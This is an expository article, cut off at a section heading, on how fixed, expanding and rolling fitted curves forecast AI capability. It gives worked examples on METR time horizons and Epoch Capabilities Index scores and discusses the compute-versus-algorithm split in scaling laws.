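# Fixed and updated fitted curves in forecasts of AI capability and risk

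## What it means to hold a fitted curve fixed

Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) usually begin with a fitted curve. A forecaster plots the test scores of released AI models against their release dates or the computing power used to train them, and chooses a formula whose curve runs close to the points. The forecaster then extends the curve over months or years for which no scores exist yet. Such forecasts matter for safety as well as for business. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* that many leading developers have promised to let measured capabilities decide which safeguards a system needs, so a forecast of capability is also a rough forecast of when stronger safeguards will be required.

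When a new model is scored, a forecaster can either keep the existing curve and measure how far the score lies from it, or refit the curve with the new score included. The two practices can give quite different forecasts from the same scores.

### The curve and its parameters

Let y be the outcome to forecast, such as a test score, and x the quantity that the forecast relies on, such as a date. A fitted curve then has the form

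y = f(x; θ) + ε

Here f is the functional form, such as a straight line or an S-shaped curve. The parameters θ are the numbers that determine where the curve lies and how steep it is. The error ε is the gap between the curve and an observed point. For a straight line, f(x; θ) = a + bx, and θ consists of the intercept a and the slope b.

The most common way to choose the parameters is least squares. For any trial values of a and b, the method squares the vertical gap between each point and the line and adds up the squares. The least-squares estimate is the pair of values with the smallest total. Squaring keeps gaps above the line from cancelling gaps below it. It also makes one large gap count for more than several small ones, so a single odd point at the end of a short series can tilt the line. A hat marks an estimate, so θ̂ is the value of θ estimated from the data.

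Some AI measures grow exponentially, and forecasters fit a straight line to the logarithm of these measures. The line has the form log₂ h = a + bx, where h is the measure and x is the date in years. Because the slope b is constant, moving 1/b years forward from any date raises log₂ h by one, which doubles h. A straight line on a logarithmic scale therefore means a constant doubling time of 1/b years.

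### The time horizon

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of this multiplying kind. Its time horizon is the length of task that an AI model completes with a given probability, usually 50%, where "length" means the time a human expert needs. METR has skilled people attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For tasks without reliable human times it falls back on estimates. Each AI model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the successes and failures:

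p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the probability that an AI model succeeds at a task, and t is the time the task takes a human. Each model has its own h and β. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives roughly 0.6 as the average β on the original tasks. For a model with that slope and a time horizon of one hour, every doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by e^0.6, or about 1.8. The curve predicts success on 65% of attempts at half-hour tasks, 50% at one-hour tasks, 35% at two-hour tasks and 23% at four-hour tasks. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 80%, about 12 minutes. This gap between the two horizons is typical, as Kwa and colleagues found 80%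 time horizons roughly five times shorter than 50% ones.

A time horizon is the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate, as METR (2026) explains in a note on the measure's limitations. People often misread it as the time for which the AI can work unattended, or think that a two-hour time horizon means an even chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of the tasks near that length and always failed on another third.

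The logistic shape is a modelling choice. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) define the time horizon for any curve of success probability that falls as human time rises. It is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The choice of curve affects the estimate near the edge of the task suite. In a note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) tried about a dozen reasonable curves on Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, and the resulting 50% time horizons varied by a factor of about 1.5.

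The first fit gives one time horizon per AI model, and a second fit gives the trend across models. Kwa and colleagues fitted a least-squares line to the logarithm of the time horizon against release date for 13 models released from 2019 to early 2025. They obtained a doubling time of 212 days (95% interval 171 to 249 days), which means the time horizon grew by a factor of about 3.3 each year. Nguyen and Fithian stress that the first fit does not use release dates, so the method does not build in the exponential growth found in the data.

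### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The second measure comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that compiles data on AI. It starts from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. A single benchmark has a short useful life, because weak models all score near zero on it and strong ones all score near the maximum. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins many benchmarks into one scale; Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 of them, with results for 264 models. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that links them:

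expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4. On WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, the expected score rises from 39% at a capability of 140 to 59% at 150. On ARC-AGI, which has a steep slope, it rises from 25% to 72% over the same range.

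The curve has the same shape as METR's, but METR measures difficulty by how long tasks take humans, while Epoch AI estimates every C, D and α together from the scores alone. Only differences between models are meaningful, because adding ten points to all capabilities and all difficulties would leave every expected score unchanged. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which used least squares with a small penalty on extreme values. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains the change to a method with better-founded uncertainty ranges.

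Forecasters usually draw a straight line through the ECI itself, without taking logarithms as they do for the time horizon. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a gain of 5 points went with roughly one doubling of the time horizon when the index began, so steady ECI growth and a constant doubling time described much the same progress. This agreement is not wholly independent evidence, because METR's results are among the index's 59 inputs.

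### Two senses of "fixed"

Every forecast has a forecast origin, the date T at which someone makes it and after which it uses no data. It also has a forecast horizon, k, the distance it reaches beyond T. With these, the forecast is

ŷ(T + k) = f(x(T + k); θ̂(T))

A curve is fixed across the forecast horizon when the same f and θ̂(T) are used for every year ahead. Ho and colleagues forecast this way. On their own scale, where one unit equals more than 20 points of the published ECI, the best models had been gaining 0.55 units a year, and they extended that rate for three years to forecast a gain of about 1.65 units by October 2028. Every forecast over several periods must hold something fixed in this way, because there is no future data to re-estimate from. A forecaster who expects the slope to change must still choose a rule today for how it will change, and that rule stays fixed across the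 horizon.

A curve can also be fixed across forecast origins, which means that the forecaster keeps the θ̂ estimated at the earlier origin even after new scores come in. For example, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in the November 2026 issue of Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the ECI, above what the "pre-Astra trend" for reasoning models would have predicted. (A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers; Astra is a recent OpenAI model.) The comparison works only because the line was fitted to scores from before Astra. If Epoch AI had refitted it with the newest scores, the line would have moved towards them and Fable's result would have looked less surprising.

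Neither kind of fixity implies the other. Someone who refits a straight line every month and extends it to 2030 holds the curve fixed across the forecast horizon but not across origins. Someone else might have written down a curve in 2025 whose doubling time shrinks every year, and not revised it since. That curve is fixed in both senses, even though it predicts accelerating growth. Arguments over whether "the trend has changed" often confuse a fixed curve with constant growth. Faster growth is evidence against a fixed straight line, but a fixed accelerating curve may have predicted it.

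### What can change, and what can stay

"The curve" in such arguments covers several things, and a forecaster can hold some of them fixed while changing others.

The most basic thing to hold fixed is the curve's functional form. METR compared three shapes for the trend in time horizons up to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than either a straight line in unlogged hours or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. A later reanalysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that the data can't determine the shape. The disagreement matters more for forecasts than for describing the past, because curves that nearly match over the observed years can diverge quickly afterwards.

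A fitted curve's parameters can change while its form stays the same. Epoch AI describes the record ECI scores of reasoning models since September 2024 as a straight line rising 14 points a year, and the record scores of models without such reasoning as a straight line rising 6 points a year.

A forecast also depends on the path of the inputs, x(T + k) in the formula above. Ho and colleagues relate capability to training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, by C = k log F + b, where F is the compute, k is now the gain per unit of log compute (not the forecast horizon), and b reflects the quality of the algorithms. With their central estimate of k, ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units. Forecasting capability from this equation requires an assumption about how fast compute will grow. If its growth slows, forecast capability rises more slowly, even with k and b unchanged.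 A trend fitted against calendar time needs no separate compute forecast, but its slope includes the past growth of compute, so extending the trend implicitly assumes similar growth.

The measuring scale can change too. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) records that the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes when METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, although the model was the same. METR's results page warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the enlarged suite. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updates the suite again, adding tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

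Finally, the error spread is the typical size of ε. It includes real differences between models released at about the same time and errors in measuring them. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR had treated as exact. The intervals around individual time horizons widened by 14%, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A forecaster who accepts this result can keep the same line but should be less sure of any one model's time horizon.

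### Fixed, expanding and rolling fits

If the form and the scale stay the same, forecasters have three standard schemes for handling new data. The schemes differ in which data are used to compute θ̂(T).

A fixed fit uses only the data up to some first origin, T₀. At every later origin, the forecaster reads predictions from the same curve and uses new scores only to check it.

An expanding fit re-estimates the parameters at each forecast origin, using all the data observed so far. As data accumulate, each new score influences the fitted line less than the one before. After a structural break (a date at which the parameters or the form of the relationship change), old observations keep the estimate near its former value for some time.

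A rolling fit also re-estimates the curve at each origin, but only on a recent window of set length, such as the past two years. As the window moves forward, the oldest scores drop out, so a past break eventually stops affecting the estimate. But the sample is smaller, and when the window contains few models, one exceptional release can change the slope considerably. The forecaster also has to choose the window's length without knowing when the next break will come.

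Published figures do not always belong clearly to one scheme. *Time Horizon 1.1* gives doubling times for the whole series since 2019, for models since 2023 and for models since 2024, and the doubling time is shorter for later starting years. The second and third figures look like rolling fits because they leave out older models. But if METR keeps 2023 as the starting year while adding new models, the sample will grow, and the estimate will behave like an expanding fit with a later start.

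## Three ways of fitting compared on the same scores

Epoch AI publishes the scores behind its line of 14 points a year, so anyone can refit them under each scheme. Using the ECI as it stood on 1 September 2026, Epoch AI selected the 13 reasoning models that beat all earlier reasoning models on release. The table below lists them, along with a line fitted to the first six.

| Model | Released | Day | ECI | Line through first six | Gap |
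|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 12 Sep 2024 | 0 | 136.64 | 137.62 | −0.98 |
| o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | 96 | 142.67 | 141.32 | +1.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 Mar 2025 | 200 | 144.63 | 145.32 | −0.69 |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 216 | 147.06 | 145.93 | +1.13 |
| o3-pro | 10 Jun 2025 | 271 | 147.51 | 148.05 | −0.54 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 329 | 150.00 | 150.28 | −0.28 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 Oct 2025 | 390 | 150.29 | 152.62 | −2.33 |
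| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 432 | 153.06 | 154.24 | −1.18 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 Dec 2025 | 455 | 155.07 | 155.12 | −0.05 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 511 | 156.22 | 157.28 | −1.06 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 Mar 2026 | 539 | 158.55 | 158.35 | +0.20 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 Apr 2026 | 588 | 161.71 | 160.24 | +1.47 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | 635 | 162.48 | 162.05 | +0.43 |

### A line from August 2025

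Suppose the forecast origin is 7 August 2025, the day OpenAI released GPT-5. Only six record scores exist at that point, so a fixed fit, an expanding fit and a rolling fit on the last six scores all give the same line. The least-squares slope is

b = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)²

where x is the day number, y is the score, and a bar marks an average. The six scores average 144.75, and their dates average day 185.3. The top of the fraction comes to 2,748.6 and the bottom to 71,463, which gives a slope of 0.03846 points a day, or 14.0 a year. A least-squares line always passes through the point of averages, so the forecast for any day x is

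144.75 + 0.03846 × (x − 185.3)

Claude Fable 5 came out on day 635. The line gives 144.75 + 17.30 = 162.05 for that day, and the model scored 162.48, so the forecast was off by 0.43 points after ten months.

The other six forecasts were good too. Across all seven models released after the origin, the average absolute gap between score and line was just under one point. At this slope, one point is about 26 days of progress. The line predicted these new records almost as closely as it matched the six scores used to fit it, which lie 0.8 points from it on average.

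The table makes the line look more accurate than it is in one respect, because it includes only models that set a record. A period without a new record therefore adds no errors to the table. No model in the September data beat Claude Fable 5 over the summer of 2026, so on 1 September the record still stood at 162.48, while the line had risen to 165.3. As a forecast of the record on that date, the line was almost three points too high. It is better read as a forecast of what the next record-breaking model will score, given its release date.

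### Refitting in June 2026

When the forecast origin moves to 9 June 2026, all 13 scores are available. The three schemes now use different data to forecast the score of a record model released on 9 November, day 788.

The fixed fit keeps the old line. It gives 144.75 + 0.03846 × 602.7, or 167.9.

The expanding fit uses all 13 scores, which average 151.22 at day 358.6. Its slope is 17,553 / 452,049 = 0.03883 points a day, or 14.2 a year. Its forecast is 151.22 + 0.03883 × 429.4, again 167.9. Refitting made almost no difference because the seven new scores had fallen close to the old line.

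The rolling fit uses the last six scores, from Gemini 3 Pro to Claude Fable 5. Their mean score is 157.85 and their mean day is 526.7. The slope is 1,425.2 / 29,993 = 0.04752 points a day, or 17.4 a year. The forecast is 157.85 + 0.04752 × 261.3, or 170.3. This line is steeper because the first of the six scores is more than a point below the old line and the last two are above it.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and Bogaart and colleagues report its score as 174.

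| Fit | Scores used | Points a year | Forecast for 9 Nov 2026 | Shortfall against 174 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed since August 2025 | 6 | 14.0 | 167.9 | 6.1 |
| Expanding | 13 | 14.2 | 167.9 | 6.1 |
| Rolling, last six | 6 | 17.4 | 170.3 | 3.7 |

All three forecasts were too low. The fixed line does not reach 174 until the middle of April 2027, about five months after Claude Fable 5.2 arrived. Epoch AI uses the expanding fit as its own trend line and surrounds it with a band meant to contain the next record score 90% of the time. For 9 November the band runs from about 164.4 to 173.9, so 174 is at its upper edge. The statistical tests described later address how surprising this is. Bogaart and colleagues caution that the score is a single data point, although Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, names OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra alongside Claude Fable 5.2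 at the top of the index.

The rolling fit came closest, and the length of its window hardly mattered: any window from the last four scores to the last eight gives a forecast between 169.8 and 171.0. But the ranking depends on the forecast date. When Claude Fable 5's score is forecast six months ahead, from 11 December 2025, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro, the rolling fit is the least accurate of the three. The last six scores then rise at only 11.5 points a year and give a forecast of 159.5, which is 2.9 points too low. An expanding fit on all nine scores available gives 160.7, which is 1.8 too low. The line fixed in August, which ignores the three newest scores, is the most accurate, at 0.4 too low.

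Two or three modest releases in late 2025 lowered the rolling slope, and a run of strong ones in early 2026 raised it. The rolling slope was 14.0 points a year in August 2025, 11.5 in December and 17.4 in June 2026. The expanding slope stayed between 13.1 and 14.2 at those three dates.

### The same method from June 2024

The August 2025 line looks like a good advertisement for fitting once and holding on. An earlier origin gives a very different impression. These are the record scores in the same data from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from models without reasoning training:

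| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 Mar 2023 | 126.19 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 Feb 2024 | 126.51 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 9 Apr 2024 | 127.61 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 128.80 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 Jun 2024 | 130.00 |

The five scores average 127.82, and their dates average 326.8 days after GPT-4's release. The fitted line has a slope of 882.3 / 140,349 = 0.00629 points a day, or 2.3 a year. Claude Fable 5 came out on day 1,183, for which the line gives 127.82 + 0.00629 × 856.2, or 133.2. The AI model scored 162.48, so the forecast was 29 points too low.

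The line from June 2024 was less accurate than the line from August 2025 even over the same ten-month horizon, so the longer horizon of its two-year forecast does not fully explain its error. OpenAI's o3 came out almost exactly ten months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scored 147.06. The June 2024 line gives 130.6 for that date, a miss of 16.5 points, compared with 0.4 for the August 2025 line.

The arrival of reasoning models in September 2024 may explain part of this miss, but not all of it. GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI classes as a non-reasoning model, scored 137.63 in February 2025. The line gives 130.3 for that date, more than seven points too low, even though it was fitted to models of that kind. A later section discusses why the slope changed.

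Part of the error came from including GPT-4, which came out nearly a year before the other four models and so strongly influenced the slope. Without it, the line fitted to the four scores from 2024 rises 11.5 points a year and gives 152.6 for June 2026. That is still ten points too low, but much closer than 133.2.

A forecaster in June 2024 could not have told that the line was bad from the usual check, how closely it fits its own data. The five scores lie 0.8 points from the line on average, the same as for the six scores behind the successful line of August 2025. The forecaster did have other reasons to doubt the line, which depends heavily on one model's score. The scores also bend upwards around the line, with Claude 3 Opus 1.5 points below it and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.3 points above. But with five scores, a bend like that could easily have been chance.

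Drawing a straight line through a handful of record scores therefore worked very well for ten months from one origin and failed badly from another. The success from August 2025 is evidence that the pace of progress was steady over those ten months. It is much weaker evidence that fixed lines can be trusted in general, since a forecaster does not know in advance whether the pace will stay steady.

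Refitting the line would have removed most of the forecast error. Suppose three hypothetical forecasters were predicting, on 7 August 2025, Claude Fable 5's score the following June. The first has kept the line from June 2024. The second has refitted at each new record, using all 11 overall records since GPT-4, and now has a slope of 12.3 points a year. The third uses only the latest six records.

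| Fit at August 2025 | Points a year | Forecast for 9 Jun 2026 | Shortfall against 162.48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed since June 2024 | 2.3 | 133.2 | 29.3 |
| Expanding since March 2023 | 12.3 | 158.5 | 4.0 |
| Rolling, last six | 14.0 | 162.0 | 0.4 |

The rolling fit does best here because its window happens to begin with o1-mini, the first record-setting reasoning model, so it includes no scores from before the change. The expanding fit still includes five scores from the slower period. The order is the reverse of the one from December 2025, when there was no lasting change to adjust to and the rolling fit was responding to noise.

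### Scores that the forecasters did not have

Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time with exactly these numbers, because Epoch AI re-estimates the whole index as results arrive. A model's score therefore depends on the score vintage, the version of the scores published on a given date. Every figure in the tables above, apart from the 174, comes from the vintage of 1 September 2026. For example, that vintage's estimate for GPT-5.2 Pro draws on benchmark results that may not have existed in December 2025. The exercise leaves later models out of the fit, but the earlier models' scores can still reflect later information.

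For recent models, the score revisions are small compared with the larger forecast errors, but not compared with the smaller ones. ProPakistani, a news site, reported Claude Fable 5's first score as 161, about 1.5 points below its September figure. Against that first score, the August 2025 line would have been one point too high instead of 0.4 too low. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives an earlier score for Gemini 3 Pro of 153.99, about a point above its September figure.

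GPT-4's score matters more because it strongly affects the 2024 line. The September data give it a 90% interval of about 121 to 130. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's data, lists it as 122 in a version that already includes the 174. Using 122 and leaving the other four scores unchanged raises the slope from 2.3 to 5.9 points a year. The forecast for June 2026 becomes 140.7, which is still 22 points too low, but the change in slope shows that the estimate of 2.3 points a year is sensitive to a revision of one score.

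The November result needs the most care because the score of 174 comes from a later version of the scores than the lines it is compared with. Epoch AI had just moved to its new Bayesian method, which shifted scores by about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4, according to Bogaart and colleagues, though individual scores could move further. Lee's earlier analysis, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave Astra a score of 166, and by November its score was 169. The 12 September issue of *The Epoch Brief* had already reported Astra's record, and the August 2025 line gives 165.7 for that day. The earlier score puts Astra almost exactly on the line, while the November score puts it more than three points above. If Claude Fable 5.2's score is inflated by a similar amount relative to the September scale, the change of version accounts for about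 half of the fixed line's 6.1-point miss, and the rolling fit was nearly right.

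## Moving along a curve and the curve itself moving

The worked examples related scores to dates, but AI models improve because developers train them with more compute and find better ways to use it. A trend over time combines both effects, so it can bend because developers changed how fast they increase compute or because the relationship between compute and scores changed. A forecaster who sees a bend needs to know which happened. If only compute growth changed, the old curve relating compute to scores still holds, and the forecaster needs a new forecast of compute. If the relationship changed, the forecaster needs a new curve.

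### Splitting the trend

The equation that Ho and colleagues use for capability and training compute shows the two effects separately once the algorithm term depends on the date t:

C(t) = k log F(t) + b(t)

As before, C is capability, F is training compute and k is the gain per unit of (natural) log compute. The term b(t) covers everything else that changes, such as better algorithms, better data and new stages of training. The slope of the time trend is then

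dC/dt = k · d(log F)/dt + db/dt

The term with k represents movement along the scaling curve. A developer who trains a bigger model with last year's methods moves up the existing line on a plot of capability against log compute. The term db/dt is the rate at which the line itself rises. When the line rises, the same compute produces a better model.

Ho and colleagues estimate k at 0.168 and the yearly rise in b at 0.297. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, its logarithm rises by 1.504 a year, so compute contributes 0.168 × 1.504 = 0.253 units a year and the whole trend is 0.55 units a year. If chips run short and compute only doubles each year, it contributes 0.168 × 0.693 = 0.116 units, and the trend falls to 0.413.

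| Years after the slowdown | Gain from compute | Gain from the shift | Total gain | Gain on the old time trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.89 | 1.24 | 1.65 |

After three years, the old line against time is 0.41 units too high, or about nine months of progress at the earlier pace. But k never changed, and b kept rising as before. A forecaster who kept the equation and entered the true compute figures would have made no error.

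A plot against time can't show that this is what happened, because it would have the same bend if compute had kept growing 4.5-fold while the yearly rise in b fell from 0.297 to 0.160. Separating the two cases requires data on compute. Comparing models that share a recipe but differ in compute gives an estimate of k, and comparing models from different dates with equal compute shows how far b has moved.

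The example is too simple in one way, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model the time horizon and assume that investment in compute also contributes to algorithmic progress. If the rise in b slowed in the same proportion as the growth of log compute, the trend in the example would fall to 0.25 units a year instead of 0.41. Holding b(t) to its past path is therefore a forecast about research, and a slowdown in compute could make it wrong.

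### Whether compute growth has changed

In May 2024 Epoch AI tested whether the growth of training compute had undergone a structural break. It compared a single exponential with an exponential that changes slope, one that both changes slope and jumps, and a hyperbola. For notable models in general, compute had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, and none of the alternatives fit reliably better than the single exponential.

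The result was different for frontier models, meaning those among the ten largest by training compute at release. For these, an exponential with a change of slope fit best in every random resampling of the data. Growth slowed to about 4.2-fold a year (90% interval 3.6 to 4.9) around 2018. That estimate leaves out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems that spent most of their compute on simulated games. Including them lowers the best-fit estimate of recent growth to 3.3-fold a year. With k at 0.168, this choice changes compute's contribution to capability by only 0.04 units a year.

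Two and a half years ago, Epoch AI recommended 4-fold to 5-fold growth as the baseline for the near future, unless bottlenecks or breakthroughs intervened. An October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. Companies also use chips to serve customers and run experiments, so chip sales don't directly measure the growth of training runs. But if training runs grew only that fast, compute would contribute 0.15 units a year instead of 0.25.

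Anthropic's recent disclosures also fit the old trend poorly. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵, and fourfold yearly growth from there would give nearly 2 × 10²⁷ by mid-2026. The comparison is imperfect because Epoch AI's trend describes the largest models, while Kaplan's statement covers "most" of Anthropic's. In a reply under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov points out that the company's biggest models may well have used more.

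### How much of the progress was a shift

To split past progress between movement along the curve and movement of the curve itself, Ho and colleagues first estimated k by measuring how capability rose with log compute in three families of Meta's LLaMA models. They used families because models within one share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. They then subtracted k log F from the capability of each frontier model to get b, and measured how fast b had risen. By this estimate, the shift in the curve accounted for 0.297 of the 0.55 units a year, slightly more than half.

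The same result is more often stated as an efficiency gain. If b rises by 0.297 a year, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The reported range for this factor is 1 to 50. Much of the spread comes from k, which was 0.20 for LLaMA 2 and 0.12 for LLaMA 3.1. A lower k attributes more progress to b, and k is also the denominator of the exponent. Using the lower value therefore raises the central efficiency gain from 4-fold to 20-fold, but raises the yearly increase in b only from 0.26 to 0.40. This uncertainty is tolerable in a forecast of the time trend at familiar rates of compute growth, but not in a forecast of what happens when compute stops growing, which rests on b alone.

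MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to match an existing capability fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025, compared with about 3-fold in an older study of pretraining that ended in 2023. The estimate comes from fitting a line through the models that reached each capability level with the least compute. Such estimates depend heavily on where the comparison starts. If the first model to reach a level was trained inefficiently, later progress will seem very fast.

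Estimates of the shift's share have grown over time. In 2024, Epoch AI credited scale with about two-thirds of the previous decade's improvement in language models. By Ho and colleagues' figures, compute accounts for slightly less than half of recent progress, and Kaplan now writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. A rough calculation supports Kaplan's view. A 2026 model trained with 10²⁶ operations used five times GPT-4's compute, which adds 0.27 units at k = 0.168. Three years of progress at 0.55 units a year come to 1.65 units, so movement along the curve would explain about a sixth of the total. However, this value of k comes from older Meta models, and Anthropic's recipe could have a different k.

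Compute still matters, although the compute of a single training run has become a poor guide to capability. Because b is a remainder, it includes the effect of any compute that F leaves out, such as compute spent on experiments, on generating synthetic training data, and on large models whose outputs are used to train smaller ones. Ho and colleagues dropped models trained on larger models' outputs from their data for this reason. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

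The equation also assumes that the curve shifts by the same amount everywhere. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that it might not, because many innovations help large training runs more than small ones. In Davidson's invented example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The old algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ to match the new model, so the efficiency gain looks like 3.3-fold. But at the 2025 scale, the new algorithms only match what the old ones achieve with 2.5 × 10²⁵, a gain of 2.5-fold. The gain differs between the two scales because k has changed. When k changes over time, the slope of the time trend has a further term, log F · dk/dt, and progress cannot be divided uniquely between compute and algorithms. Ho and colleagues assume that k is constant because they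 did not have enough data to test whether it changes.

### Scaling curves in training

A developer can measure a scaling curve directly by training a series of small models with one recipe. The curve usually tracks pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text in documents it has not seen. In the best-known early example, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues found that loss falls as a power of compute, with an exponent of about −0.05. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. Their fits implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text.

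Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) overturned that advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. From more than 400 training runs they concluded that model size and text should grow in equal proportion. One of their fitted curves is

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters in the model and D the number of tokens (pieces of words) it trains on. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.99. Its successor Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For about the same compute, the formula gives 1.94, and Chinchilla did beat Gopher on most benchmarks. Correcting the allocation therefore shifted the curve of loss against compute for every developer who adopted it.

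Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the older result on the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Training usually works best when this rate shrinks towards the end of a run. The 2020 study used the same schedule for runs of every length, which made short runs look worse than they would have with a schedule suited to their length. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) later reproduced the 2020 rule and traced the discrepancy to other details, including how the 2020 study counted compute and tuned its smaller models. On either explanation, the original curve fitted its runs well, but it described a particular way of training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* treats the episode as an exception, since developers have otherwise kept such settings close to their best values.

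A scaling curve can also bend without any change of recipe. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022) proposed a formula for this in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*. With one bend it is

L = a + m · F^(−c₀) · (1 + (F/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here a is the level the loss approaches and m sets the curve's height. The exponent is −c₀ far below the compute level d, where the last factor is close to one, and −(c₀ + c₁) far above it. The parameter f controls how gradual the change is. One fixed formula covers both sides of the bend, but training runs far below d contain almost no information about d or c₁, so a forecaster who has only those runs can't predict the bend.

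Most forecasts concern what models can do, and predicting task performance from loss is less dependable. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed published data and found predictable scaling in 39% of cases. Small changes in the experimental setting, such as a different validation text, could change the pattern completely. By contrast, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* that a simple power law described benchmark accuracy well for models of up to 17 billion parameters. They kept the ratio of training text to model size fixed, which removes one factor that can disrupt such a curve.

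Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) uses two curves in sequence. The first predicts a model's Elo rating, a score based on users' votes between pairs of answers, from the model's release date. The second predicts performance on agent benchmarks from that rating. This type of forecast relies on both relationships staying the same.

Reinforcement learning (RL), the later training stage in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards, has a different curve again. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) spent more than 400,000 hours of processor time on it for *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They found that the success rate follows an S-shape:

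R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (F_mid/F)^B)

R₀ is the starting success rate, A the ceiling, F_mid the compute needed for half the possible gain, and B the steepness. A curve fitted to the early part of a run with the paper's preferred recipe closely predicted the result at 100,000 hours. Some changes to the recipe mainly lowered F_mid, which is equivalent to having more compute. Others raised A to a level the old recipe could not reach with any amount of compute, so an efficiency multiplier such as "6 times a year" can't express that improvement.

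A scaling curve applies to a new model only if the developer keeps the same architecture, data mix, training settings and rule for dividing compute between model size and amount of training text. If the curve predicts task performance, the later training stages also have to stay the same.

### When loss and capability part ways

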